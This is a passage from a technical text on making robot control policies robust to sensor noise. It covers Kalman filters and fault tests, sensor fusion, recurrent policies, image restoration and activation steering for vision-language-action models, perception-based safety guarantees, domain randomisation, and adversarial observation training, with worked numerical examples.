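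*LocoFormer* (2025), by Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, extends the memory-based approach to much larger changes. The policy trained on many randomly generated robot bodies, and its memory spans several attempts instead of half a second. The paper reports that the policy kept robots walking after motor failures, and that in extreme cases they fell in early attempts and did better in later ones. The wider training range lets the policy handle more kinds of damage, but a robot can learn from a fall only if the fall doesn't disable it.

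## Estimating the true state despite noise

A policy that uses only its latest reading passes any error in that reading on to the motors. An estimator reduces the error by combining the reading with other information, such as where the robot was a moment ago and which command it has received since. This works as long as the estimator's assumptions about the errors are roughly right. If they are wrong, the estimate can be worse than one made without the sensor.

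### The Kalman filter in one dimension

The standard estimator is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. In one dimension it keeps two numbers, an estimate $\hat x$ and the variance $P$ of the estimate's error. Suppose a cart moves along a rail while a distance sensor measures its position in centimetres. In the prediction step, the filter adds the commanded movement $u$ to the estimate, and it adds the variance $q$ of the execution error to $P$:

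$$\hat x^- = \hat x + u, \qquad P^- = P + q.$$

In the correction step, it moves the prediction part of the way towards the new reading $y$, whose noise has variance $r$:

$$K = \frac{P^-}{P^- + r}, \qquad \hat x = \hat x^- + K\,(y - \hat x^-), \qquad P = (1-K)\,P^-.$$

The fraction $K$, called the gain, is close to 1 when the prediction is much less certain than the sensor reading and close to 0 when it is much more certain.

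Say the estimate is 20 cm with a variance of 0.8, and the software commands a movement of 10 cm. Wheel slip adds a variance of 3.2. The predicted position is then 30 cm with a variance of 4. If the sensor's variance is 1, the gain is 4/5 = 0.8. A reading of 32 cm moves the estimate to 31.6 cm, and the new variance is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. This is lower than the sensor's variance because the prediction also contained information. The next movement raises the variance to 4 again, so the gain stays at 0.8.

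For a linear system with Gaussian noise of known variance, no other estimator has a smaller mean square error. In practice the variances are often guesses, and they change as sensors age. Suppose dirt raises the sensor's variance from 1 to 9 while the filter still assumes 1. The gain remains 0.8, and the actual error variance after one reading is

$$(1-K)^2 P^- + K^2 r_{\text{true}} = 0.04 \times 4 + 0.64 \times 9 = 5.92.$$

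Ignoring the sensor would have left the variance at 4. The filter still outputs 0.8, because the formula for $P$ doesn't use the readings.

| Sensor and filter | Gain at first reading | Error variance after one reading | After many readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sensor, filter assumes 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Dirty sensor, filter assumes 1 | 0.80 | 5.92 | 6.13 |
| Dirty sensor, filter assumes 9 | 0.31 | 2.77 | 4.00 |
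| Sensor ignored | 0 | 4.00 | grows without limit |

Ignoring the dirty sensor helps only briefly. Each movement without a reading adds 3.2 to the variance, which reaches 7.2 after the second movement, higher than it ever gets with the wrongly set filter. The best response is to keep using the sensor with a lower gain, which requires noticing that the sensor has become worse.

Overestimating sensor noise is safer than underestimating it. If the sensor is clean but the filter uses a noise variance of 9, the error variance after one reading is 2.01. This is worse than the achievable 0.8 but better than ignoring the sensor. It is also lower than the 2.77 that the filter calculates.

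### Lag and bias

A low gain suppresses noise but makes the estimate slow to follow real changes. Suppose the rail slopes and the cart rolls an extra 0.5 cm between readings, which the prediction step leaves out. If the movement per reading is $v$, the estimate settles at a distance of

$$\frac{1-K}{K}\,v$$

behind the cart. With a gain of 0.8 this is only 0.13 cm, but with a gain of 0.1 it is 4.5 cm. The lower gain reduces the contribution of the sensor's noise from 0.82 to 0.23 cm, so here it removes half a centimetre of noise at the price of more than four centimetres of lag. Adding the rolling speed to the state as a second unknown removes the lag, because the filter then learns the speed from the readings and includes it in its predictions.

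A filter cannot remove unmodelled bias, whatever the gain. If the sensor reads 2 cm too high, a gain of 0.8 puts the estimate 1.6 cm off after one reading and 1.92 cm off after two, and the error approaches the full 2 cm. A lower gain only delays this. The filter can separate noise from signal because noise shifts each reading away from the prediction by a different amount, whereas a constant bias soon becomes part of the prediction.

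Adding the bias to the state doesn't help when this is the only sensor, because a cart at 30 cm with a bias of 2 cm produces the same readings as a cart at 32 cm with no bias. A switch on the rail that closes when the cart reaches a known position would allow the filter to distinguish the two cases.

### Surprise as a fault test

The gap between the actual and the predicted reading can reveal that an assumption is wrong. Engineers call this gap the innovation. Dividing it by its expected size gives a measure of surprise:

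$$z = \frac{y - \hat x^-}{\sqrt{P^- + r}}.$$

For the cart with a clean sensor, the expected size of the gap between reading and prediction is $\sqrt{4+1} = 2.24$ cm. If the filter predicted 30 cm and the sensor reads 32 cm, the surprise is $2/2.24 = 0.9$, which is ordinary. A reading of 40 cm would have a surprise of $10/2.24 = 4.5$, and a working sensor would produce one that large less than once in 100,000 readings.

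A common rule raises an alarm when the surprise is above 3 or below −3. Without a fault, this happens about once in 370 readings, or every 18 seconds at 20 readings per second, so one alarm is weak evidence of a fault. The rule also misses most readings from the dirty sensor, because only about one in eight goes beyond these limits in the long run. Averaging $z^2$ over a window works much better. Without a fault, the average should be close to 1, and over 20 readings it exceeds 1.9 in only about one window in 100. With the dirty sensor, its expected value is 3.7.

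More wheel slip can also raise the average. The signs of consecutive surprises help to tell the two faults apart. If the sensor has become noisier, the filter corrects its estimate too much after each reading, so consecutive surprises tend to have opposite signs. If the wheels slip more than the filter allows for, the estimate lags behind the cart and consecutive surprises tend to have the same sign.

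Many filters discard a reading that is too far from the predicted value, given the filter's variance. This protects the estimate from a single wild value, but it can also make the filter reject correct readings. Suppose someone pushes the cart 10 cm along the rail. The filter rejects the next two readings, but its variance grows with each rejection, so it accepts the third. If the filter is set up for wheels that hardly slip ($q = 0.01$), the variance grows so slowly that the filter rejects about 1,000 correct readings before accepting one.

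All of these tests miss slow drift. If the sensor's bias grows by 0.01 cm per reading, the estimate follows the drift, and the prediction for each new reading already contains nearly all of the accumulated error. The gap between prediction and reading averages only 0.0125 cm, while the expected size of a single gap is 2.24 cm. After 1,000 readings the estimate is 10 cm off, but the gaps still look normal. Averaging the gaps would take about 290,000 readings to reveal the drift with confidence, and by then the sensor would be 29 m off. The sagging camera mount in the previous section, at 0.1 mm per day, would be even harder to detect this way.

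### Combining several sensors

Sensor fusion means combining measurements from several sensors into one estimate. If their errors are independent, the best weights are proportional to $1/\text{variance}$, and these inverse variances add up:

$$\frac{1}{P} = \frac{1}{P^-} + \frac{1}{r_1} + \frac{1}{r_2}.$$

With one sensor of variance 1, this gives the same 0.8 as before, because the Kalman filter already combines a reading with a prediction. Adding a second sensor of variance 1 lowers the result to 0.44.

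A second sensor also helps detect drift. Without drift, two readings of the cart's position typically differ by 1.4 cm, so a 10 cm drift in one sensor is easy to notice, but the difference doesn't show which sensor is at fault. With three sensors, the software can take the middle value, which stays close to the truth if any one sensor fails.

Fusion works best when the sensors have different weaknesses. A gyroscope responds quickly, but the heading computed from it drifts. A camera that recognises landmarks is slower and noisier, but its errors do not build up. A filter that uses both can follow fast turns with the gyroscope and estimate the gyroscope's bias from the camera.

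These methods fail when the sensors' errors have a common cause. Suppose four cameras each have an error variance of 1, and every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5. A filter that treats the errors as independent computes a variance of 0.25 for their average, but the actual variance is 0.625. Adding more cameras with the same correlation cannot bring the actual variance below 0.5. If all the cameras were calibrated against the same misplaced marker, averaging does not reduce the bias they share.

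Comparison and voting also fail when sensors share a cause of error. Two sensors with the same error agree, so comparing them raises no alarm. Two cameras blinded by the same low sun can outvote a working lidar. Other common causes are a shared power supply, a shared mount, and two copies of one neural network that misread the same unusual object. Software can also create a common cause, for example by fusing two position estimates that both rely on the same gyroscope. Sensors that work on different physical principles are less likely to fail together, although thick fog degrades both cameras and lidars.

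### Policies with memory

The Kalman filter is a special case of the belief state from the POMDP model. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the general rule for updating a belief $b$ is

$$b'(s') \propto O(s', a, o) \sum_{s} T(s, a, s')\, b(s).$$

The sum predicts where the action has led, and the factor $O$ corrects the prediction using the observation. Calculating this exactly requires a model of the robot and its sensors, and is usually impractical when there are many states. A recurrent network avoids the calculation. It keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state $h$, and updates them at every step with a learned function:

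$$h_t = \phi(h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

Both rules take an old summary and the latest action and observation as inputs. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) describes the standard interpretation of $h$ as a compressed version of the belief state.

Training does not explicitly require a belief state, so whether one appears has to be tested. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) did this in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, using small problems with known models, where they could calculate the correct belief or approximate it with a large set of sample states. They trained recurrent networks to estimate the value of each action and, during training, measured the mutual information between hidden state and belief, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other.

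The mutual information rose for the parts of the state that mattered for choosing actions and fell for the parts that didn't. Networks with higher mutual information also earned higher returns. The networks therefore learned something like a filter, restricted to what the task needed. However, the evidence is correlational and comes from problems much simpler than controlling a robot with cameras.

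In *Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability*, Kiram, Youkana and colleagues (2026) compared policies with and without memory in simulated chemotherapy, where the policy chose a drug dose at each step. The patient's state had four variables: the numbers of normal, tumour and immune cells, and the drug's concentration in the blood. In the easy condition, the policy observed all four exactly. In the hard condition, the number of normal cells was hidden, the other three readings were noisy, and random disturbances affected the patient's response. They trained each method ten times, with the following average returns and standard deviations.

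| Method | Memory | All variables, exact | One hidden, others noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent TD3 | yes | 389 ± 5 | 380 ± 12 |
| Recurrent PPO | yes | not tested | 308 ± 37 |
| TD3 | no | 368 ± 7 | −50 ± 252 |
| SAC | no | 348 ± 4 | −154 ± 220 |

Memory made a very large difference when the policy couldn't observe everything, but added little when it could. The wide spread for TD3 and SAC means their results depended heavily on the random seed, and early gains often disappeared later in training.

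The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference noise caused, because the hard condition changed three things at once. The recurrent TD3 policy also had the unusual advantage of seeing past rewards. The reward in this task is the relative number of normal cells minus the relative number of tumour cells minus the dose. A network that receives the reward, the dose and a noisy tumour reading can add them to estimate the relative number of normal cells, which is hidden. Part of the policy's success may therefore come from the rewards, which a doctor's measurements would not supply.

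Memory also helps when readings go missing. *Robust Recurrent Reinforcement Learning under Evolving Hidden Disturbances* (2023) summarises earlier tests of TD3 with a recurrent memory on simulated walking tasks. The tests included noisy readings and permanently missing ones, but the advantage over plain TD3 was clearest when some or all readings dropped out at random. An older reading is then often the only information available.

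However, recurrent policies are harder to train. Wisniewski and colleagues got poor results from PPO with memory in their blackout tests, and they found no learning rate at which it converged on their lidar task. An ordinary recurrent network also has no built-in way to represent how uncertain its estimate is. Luis (2024), in *Uncertainty Representations in State-Space Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, built a Kalman filter into the network as a layer and trained its settings together with the rest of the policy. This layer outperformed other kinds of memory on problems where good decisions depend on knowing how uncertain the estimate is.

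### Restoring damaged images

An engineer who can't retrain a large VLA model can try to clean its input instead. Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, placed a separate restoration network between the camera and the model. They recorded one successful run of each simulated task, added artificial damage to every frame, and trained the network to reproduce the undamaged frame. A network that minimises only the average pixel error tends to produce blurry pictures, so they also trained a second network to distinguish restored frames from real ones, and trained the first to produce frames that the second classified as real.

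They tested two VLA models, π0.5 and the smaller SmolVLA, on ten LIBERO tasks. They also tested SmolVLA on Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 simulated arm tasks. The table gives success rates in percent, first without restoration and then with it.

| Damage to the image | π0.5, LIBERO | SmolVLA, LIBERO | SmolVLA, Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 → 89 | 43 → 33 | 58 → 47 |
| Gaussian noise | 87 → 79 | 13 → 4 | 28 → 35 |
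| Black lines over half the image | 2 → 87 | 0 → 3 | 21 → 32 |
| Black lines over a fifth | 62 → 89 | 1 → 15 | 20 → 41 |
| Black square in the centre | 65 → 89 | 16 → 11 | 33 → 41 |
| Water drops | 68 → 87 | 11 → 15 | 40 → 43 |

Restoration almost completely recovered π0.5's performance under the black lines. Under Gaussian noise, the success rate fell from 87 to 79 percent with restoration, although the paper's text lists this case among the recoveries. If each rate comes from 100 attempts, as the whole-number percentages on LIBERO suggest, the drop could be chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. π0.5 already tolerated this level of noise well, so restoration could improve little and could still introduce errors.

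SmolVLA lost about ten percentage points on undamaged images in both benchmarks. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues think smaller models are more sensitive to the slight changes that restoration makes to every image. They propose switching the network on only when the software detects damage, but the result would then depend on how well the software does this.

The recovery from the black square may not carry over to unfamiliar scenes. The square hides the middle of the workspace, so the network has to fill it in based on its training frames, which came from the same tasks as the test. In an unfamiliar scene, it could add a plausible object in the wrong place. Unlike a blank patch, an invented object looks like a normal observation, so it hides the fact that information is missing.

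### Steering a model from inside

Another repair changes the model's activations while it runs, leaving its images and weights unchanged. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (Hong, Skifstad and colleagues, 2026) applies this repair to world action models, which predict future camera images together with the robot's actions. One of them is Cosmos-Policy, which has 2 billion parameters.

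The simplest version, activation addition, has two stages. Hong and colleagues first ran the model on pairs of clean and noisy images and averaged the differences between the resulting activations. This gives a direction $a$ that leads from "noisy" towards "clean". During use, they added a multiple of it to the model's activations $x$:

$$x \leftarrow x + \gamma a.$$

They took the direction from one LIBERO task and tested it on that task and four others, with 30 attempts per task and Gaussian noise in the camera images.

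| Steering strength $\gamma$ | Average success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26.6% |
| 0.05 | 50.8% |
| 0.1 | 67.4% |
| 0.15 | 32.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.0% |

Steering more than doubled the success rate at the best strength, but at twice that strength the robot never succeeded. The best strength also differs between tasks. At 0.15, one task still had a success rate of 80 percent, while another had fallen to 10 percent. The best strength in the table was chosen using the same five tasks on which its success was measured, so 67.4 percent is probably somewhat optimistic for a new task.

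Activation addition applies the same push whether or not it is needed. Hong and colleagues therefore developed a feedback version. It measures how far the activations are from a target along the clean direction and uses an LQR controller to choose the correction, so the push shrinks as the activations approach the target. Under Gaussian noise it reached 58.7 percent on Cosmos-Policy, less than the well-tuned fixed push. On another model, DiT4DiT, it reached 48.9 percent, slightly more than the 43.3 percent with the fixed push. Without steering, DiT4DiT reached 15.6 percent.

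Steering did not help a third model, LingBot-VA. Its success rate under noise was 59 percent without steering, 38 percent with the fixed push and 56 percent with feedback. Hong and colleagues had predicted this from the activations. In Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT, a plane in a three-dimensional summary of the activations separates clean from noisy inputs well, but in LingBot-VA it hardly separates them. Engineers can run this check before steering a model, but they need to repeat it for each setting because even in Cosmos-Policy only some tasks share a common direction.

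### Guarantees from a bound on perception error

*Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that, unlike the repairs described so far, comes with a proof that the robot will stay safe. It applies to a machine with known linear dynamics and a camera. The method is to learn a perception map that turns an image into a position, bound the map's error near its training data, and design a controller that tolerates errors up to that bound.

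The difficulty is that the error and the robot's path depend on each other. A perception error moves the robot away from the places where the map was trained, and the map becomes less accurate there. Let $D$ be the largest distance between the robot's state and the nearest training state. If the map's error is at most $E_0$ at the training states and grows by at most $s$ for each unit of distance from them, the perception error $e$ obeys

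$$e \le E_0 + sD.$$

The controller determines the other half of the loop. Let $D_0$ be the distance that would occur with perfect perception, and let $G$ be the largest factor by which the closed loop turns perception errors into movement. Then

$$D \le D_0 + G e.$$

Inserting one inequality into the other gives, as long as $sG$ is less than 1,

$$D \le \frac{D_0 + G E_0}{1 - sG}.$$

Suppose a car's planned route stays within 0.5 m of its training data, and the error is at most 0.1 m at the training data and grows by 0.2 m per metre away from it. The car stays within 1.2 m of the training data when $G = 2$, but the formula gives 4.5 m when $G = 4$. If engineers have checked the growth rate $s$ only up to 2 m away, the 4.5 m figure guarantees nothing, and they need a controller with $G$ no greater than 3. Such a controller reacts less to its readings and follows the route less closely.

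To estimate $s$, Dean and colleagues collect more images around each training state, take the steepest growth in error they find, and add a safety margin. They also show that for some systems $G$ must be below $1/s$, because otherwise a perception error within the assumed limits can prevent the robot from settling at its target.

The experiments used simple synthetic images and the driving simulator CARLA, with a vehicle that moved like a point mass. One perception map for CARLA was a neural network trained on about 30,000 images, and another matched each image to a stored set of about 200. Controllers designed for the error bound stayed close to the training data over 200 runs. An LQG controller drifted away from the training data until perception failed. Its Kalman filter assumes Gaussian noise that is the same everywhere, but the perception errors grow with distance from that data.

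The guarantee holds only if the dynamics are linear and known, the error grows smoothly around the training data, and the planned route stays close to that data. The same state must also produce the same image, apart from disturbances that change the map's output by a limited amount. Dirt on the lens or a change of season could break this last condition even if the car's position stays the same.

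Dean and Recht (2020), in *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, removed the need for exact positions during training. They trained their map from images to positions with a simple but noisy position sensor, and proved a bound on its error that holds everywhere in the region of use. They still assume known linear dynamics and that each position produces a unique image. The data required grows exponentially with the number of measured quantities. Their formula implies that halving the limit on performance loss takes 64 times as much data for two quantities and 1,024 times as much for six.

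They also explain why average accuracy is not enough. In their example, perception is perfect across an interval except at one point, and it returns zero at that point and everywhere outside the interval. A test on randomly chosen positions would almost certainly miss that point, but a suitable series of targets leads an unstable machine through it to the edge of the interval, where the machine goes out of control.

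Sun and colleagues drop the requirements that dynamics be linear and perception be smooth and invertible. Their estimator turns each perceived state into a set of possible true states using Gaussian processes, which predict a range of values instead of a single one. They then train a neural network controller together with a barrier function, which certifies that the robot cannot leave the safe region as long as the true state is in the set.

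In exchange, the guarantee is weaker, because the set contains the true state only with high probability. The method can also fail to find a controller if perception gives the same output for very different states. It then lists the perceived states that caused the failure, so engineers know where to improve the perception system.

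## Training agents with noise

An estimator reduces noise before it reaches the policy. Engineers can also train the policy with noise so that it learns to act well despite imperfect readings and motors. However, noise makes learning harder, and some policies trained with noise perform worse under noise than policies trained without it.

### How noise distorts learning

Suppose a network learns to predict a quantity $y$ from readings of $x$, and the true relation is $y = \beta x$. If the readings contain random noise, the slope that fits the data best is smaller than $\beta$:

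$$\hat\beta = \beta\,\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_n^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_x$ is the standard deviation of the true values and $\sigma_n$ that of the noise. When $\sigma_n$ is half of $\sigma_x$, the slope shrinks to $1/1.25 = 0.8$ of its true value. The smaller slope is right for prediction because an unusually high reading is probably due partly to noise, but it is right only at that noise level. The table gives the mean square error of three learned slopes, with $\beta = 1$ and $\sigma_x = 1$.

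| Noise in use | Trained without noise (slope 1) | Trained with noise 0.5 (slope 0.8) | Trained with noise 1 (slope 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

In each row, the slope learned at that row's noise level has the lowest error. The same shrinkage made the policies in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* react less to noisy object positions.

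Reinforcement learning has no correct answers to fit, and noise affects it through the critic's value estimates. Suppose ten actions are equally good, and the estimate for each contains an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The action with the highest estimate then appears, on average, $1.54\sigma$ better than it is. Many methods multiply this highest estimate by a discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, and use the result to train the value of the previous state. If this happens at every step with new errors, the overestimate $B$ settles where $B = \gamma(B + 1.54\sigma)$, which gives about $14\sigma$ for $\gamma = 0.9$.

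Overestimates cause harm only when they differ between actions, because the policy only compares actions. The errors are usually largest for actions the agent has rarely tried. One remedy is to use one critic to pick the action and a second, independently trained critic to estimate its value. SAC and TD3 also train two critics, but they use the lower of the two estimates.

More experience reduces these errors only slowly. If one action earns 0.1 points more than another, and each score has random noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the agent must try each action about 800 times before the difference is twice its standard error.

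Some agents also receive a curiosity bonus, often equal to the error in their prediction of the next observation. The bonus normally disappears once the agent knows a place well. But if the readings there contain noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared prediction error never falls below $\sigma^2$, so the bonus never disappears. Burda and colleagues (2018) put a television showing random pictures into a simulated maze and let the agent change the channel. The agent took much longer to learn to reach the goal. A bonus for improvement in prediction avoids this problem, because predictions of pure noise don't improve.

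### Noise and plasticity loss

Neural networks can become worse at learning as training goes on, a problem called plasticity loss. Noise could make this more harmful, because random noise averages out only if all readings count about equally. Soft actor-critic (SAC) stores its experience and reuses it many times, so its earliest readings can influence more updates than later ones.

*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* tests whether methods that preserve plasticity help more as noise increases. The study trained SAC for a million steps on each of three simulated tasks: a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot that had to run, and a humanoid that had to walk. It measured plasticity with a small extra task, in which the critic had to change each of its current outputs by a random amount. If $L$ is the error on this task before and after a fixed number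 of training steps, plasticity is

$$P = \frac{L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}}.$$

A network that can still learn the task completely scores 1, and one that can't learn it at all scores 0.

The most effective remedy was to reset all the networks to fresh random weights every 200,000 steps. Resets improved performance on the four-legged robot and the humanoid, although on the humanoid they no longer helped at the highest level of observation noise. Averaged over all three tasks, their relative advantage grew with observation noise but not with action noise. The study scores each method relative to the best one at the same noise level, and noise lowers the performance any method can achieve, so the same absolute gap produces a larger relative advantage at high noise.

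On the four-legged robot, most runs that never improved on random behaviour showed a severe loss of plasticity, and stronger noise made such runs more common. On the walker, the easiest task, networks trained with noise instead stayed more plastic. The study suggests that noise stopped them from settling too early on a simple behaviour.

The worst failures came from the critic. On the four-legged robot with strong observation noise, the value estimates of ordinary SAC's critic grew out of control and training never recovered. The study concludes that keeping these estimates stable matters more than preventing a network from fitting early noise, but it did not directly test whether early noisy readings cause the loss of plasticity.

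### Domain randomisation

Despite these difficulties, engineers often add noise on purpose. In domain randomisation, the simulator draws a new set of properties $\xi$ for each episode, such as masses, friction, camera position and noise levels, and training maximises the average return over all of them:

$$\max_\theta\; E_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[\,E\left[\sum_t R(s_t, a_t)\;\middle|\;\pi_\theta, \xi\right]\right].$$

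The hope is that the real robot falls somewhere inside the range $p(\xi)$, so that it looks to the policy like one more variation.

*Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes noise, which changes at every time step, from properties that stay fixed for a whole trial, such as a different camera or a worn motor. A policy can learn the wrong behaviour if one is simulated as the other.

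Suppose the measured position of a cup is typically wrong by 1 cm. If the simulator draws a new error at every step, a policy with memory can average most of the error away and learn to open the gripper only slightly wider than the cup. This policy would miss every time on a real robot whose camera mount is off by 1 cm. If the simulator instead draws one offset per episode, averaging doesn't help, and training favours other strategies, such as opening the gripper wider or changing course when a finger touches the cup too early. The same distinction between per-step and per-episode errors applies to motor gain.

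OpenAI used both kinds of error in 2018, when it trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to a requested orientation. The policy trained only in simulation. At the start of each episode, the simulator drew new sizes, masses, friction and motor strengths, many from ranges centred on values from calibrating the real hand. It gave the observations an offset that stayed fixed for the episode and new noise at every step. It also delayed and disturbed the commands, imitated play in the motors, pushed the block at random and occasionally froze the position of a tracking marker, because the real tracking system sometimes lost one.

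To see which of these mattered, OpenAI trained more policies, each without one group of variations, and tested them on the real hand. The table gives the average number of successful turns in a row over ten attempts, with each attempt capped at 50. Motion capture, which follows markers on the hand and block, is very accurate. The camera system estimated the block's position and orientation from ordinary images.

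| Variations in training | Motion capture | Cameras |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.8 | 15.2 |
| All except observation noise | 15.1 | 5.9 |
| All except physical properties | 3.5 | not tested |
| All except delays, play and similar faults | 3.5 | not tested |
| None | 1.1 | not tested |

With motion capture, leaving observation noise out of training made a difference small enough to be chance. With cameras, leaving it out cut the average result by more than half, though this gap is also uncertain because it rests on ten attempts with very uneven results. The benefit therefore probably depended on how noisy the real sensor was. Including delays, mechanical play and similar faults in training made a much clearer difference.

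The policy needed about three years of simulated experience to perform well in simulation without variations, and about 100 years with all of them. It depended on its memory, a common type of recurrent network called an LSTM. A policy without memory managed only about five turns in a row on the real hand. After five seconds of handling a simulated block, the LSTM's state was enough to predict correctly, in 80 percent of cases, whether the block was larger or smaller than average, so the policy had learned to identify some of the properties that stayed fixed during an episode.

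Unlike the policy, the critic is needed only during training, so OpenAI gave it exact readings from the simulator, including some that the real hand could not measure reliably. Observation noise therefore did not corrupt the critic's inputs, whereas it did in the plasticity study.

Choosing the ranges manually is difficult because a narrow range may exclude the real robot and a wide one may make the task too hard to learn. In 2019, OpenAI automated the choice for a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube. Training began with almost no variation. The software widened a range whenever the policy performed well at its edge and narrowed it when the policy performed badly there. The real hand solved the hardest scrambles in 20 percent of attempts.

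Swift, a racing drone that Kaufmann and colleagues described in 2023, used a more targeted approach. It beat three human champions, winning 15 of 25 races. Swift estimated its position from an on-board camera and motion sensors, and a Kalman filter corrected the drift when the camera recognised a gate. At racing speed, the errors in this estimate changed smoothly over time, so independent noise at each step would have imitated them poorly.

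Kaufmann and colleagues recorded real flights while a motion-capture system measured the drone's true path. They fitted Gaussian processes to the differences between the estimated and true paths, so the simulator could generate new errors with similar drift. The differences between predicted and actual accelerations were more repeatable, so a simpler model that looks up similar moments in the recordings was enough. They then continued training the policy in the corrected simulator.

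A fitted error model describes only the conditions in the recordings. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that Swift's perception can fail if the surroundings look different than they did in training, for example because the lighting has changed. OpenAI's wide ranges cover more possibilities, but the policy must also learn to handle many simulated robots that match no real one.

### Noise during demonstrations

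DAgger lets an unfinished policy control the robot during training, which can damage a real one. DART, which Laskey and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps the demonstrator in control and adds noise to the robot's movements:

$$a_{\text{executed}} = \pi^*(s) + n, \qquad a_{\text{recorded}} = \pi^*(s).$$

During a demonstration, the noise pushes the robot off course and the demonstrator steers it back. The recording pairs each disturbed state with the command the demonstrator intended. If a demonstrator guiding a hand to a cup corrects half of the error at each step, noise of 1 cm spreads the recorded positions by about 1.15 cm around the ideal path. The policy learns to recover within that region but not far beyond it.

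The noise added to the demonstrator's commands should resemble the mistakes the learner will make. DART trains a first policy, compares its commands with the demonstrator's on demonstrations not used in training, and uses the size and direction of the differences to set the noise for the next round. Too little noise leaves the policy unprepared for its own mistakes, while too much can make the task impossible even for the demonstrator.

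On a simulated humanoid, DART's added noise reduced the demonstrator's reward by only 5 percent, whereas the policies that DAgger ran during training earned 80 percent less than the demonstrator. When people taught a real robot to reach an object among others, DART improved performance by 62 percent over ordinary imitation.

DART prepares a policy for execution errors and for the policy's own mistakes. It does not change the sensors, so a biased camera stays biased in every recording. DART might still lead a policy to use its camera more, because random pushes would make the arm's position a less reliable indicator of where the object is. Nobody seems to have tested whether this changes what the policy learns.

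### Training against the worst observation

Random noise rarely hits a policy's weakest point, so some researchers train against the most harmful observation within a fixed limit. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues defined the state-adversarial Markov decision process for this purpose. The true state $s$ changes as usual, but an adversary can replace the observation with any $\hat s$ from a set $B(s)$, such as all readings within $\epsilon$ of the correct ones. The value of a policy against the worst adversary is

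$$V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\left[R(s,a) + \gamma V(s')\right].$$

In action-robust training, the adversary changes the action itself, whereas an adversary that changes the sensor reading can do harm only if the policy reacts to the false reading. Zhang and colleagues proved that the best policy against false readings may have to choose actions at random, and that in some problems no single policy is best from every starting state.

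They also proved that the loss in value is at most

$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\; \max_{s}\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step and $D_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the policy gives to any set of actions. This bound is very loose. For $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front is about $19{,}800\,R_{\max}$, while no policy can lose more than $200\,R_{\max}$. The bound therefore gives useful information only if a false reading changes the probabilities by less than about 1 percent.

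Its practical use is to show what training should reduce. Zhang and colleagues add a penalty to the usual loss for policies that react differently to the true and the false reading:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \kappa \sum_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big).$$

For a policy that outputs a single command, $D$ is the distance between the two commands. For a policy that outputs probabilities, $D$ is a standard measure of how much the two distributions differ. The number $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. Finding the worst reading exactly is usually impractical, so the software either searches for it in small steps or calculates an upper limit on the change.

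The penalty can lower an agent's score when nothing disturbs its readings. In a 2021 follow-up, PPO with the penalty scored about 3,600 on HalfCheetah without an attack, compared with about 7,100 for ordinary PPO. Under the strongest attack, PPO with the penalty scored about 3,000, while ordinary PPO fell below zero. On Hopper without an attack, the penalty did not reduce the score.

For ordinary sensor noise, this protection is often excessive. Suppose a command depends equally on 100 readings, each with an error of at most $\epsilon$. If all the errors push in the same direction, they change the command about 17 times as much as independent random errors typically do. A bias shared across the readings can come closer to the worst case because the errors are not independent.

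A less reactive policy is not always safer in a closed loop. For the balancing robot from the section on feedback, penalizing reactions lowers $K$, which makes the robot more sensitive to bias and can cause it to fall. RobustVLA, covered in the next section, applies worst-case training to vision-language-action models.

### Training noise and test noise

The regression example suggests that training noise should help most when it matches the noise during deployment. To check this for policies, researchers need to train them at several noise levels, including zero, and test each one at every level. Few studies do this, and their results disagree.

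Sabaa and Emam (2026), in *Closing the Regenerative-Energy Gap in Learned Path Following*, trained a PPO policy to steer a simulated electric car along a winding path. In one phase of training, they added noise of 0.02 to the observations, which the software had scaled to their allowed ranges. This corresponds to about 10 cm of sideways position and 3.6° of heading. The table gives the typical sideways distance from the path in tests, averaged over five random sequences of noise.

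| Noise in the test | Distance from the path |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.314 m |
| 0.01 | 0.308 ± 0.008 m |
| 0.02 | 0.369 ± 0.031 m |
| 0.05 | 1.549 ± 0.546 m |
| 0.10 | 2.015 ± 0.337 m |

Sabaa and Emam write that performance is unchanged up to the training level, but their figures show an 18 percent larger error at 0.02. The increase is about four times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. They also suggest that the slight improvement at 0.01 comes from training with noise, but the improvement is smaller than the variation between noise sequences.

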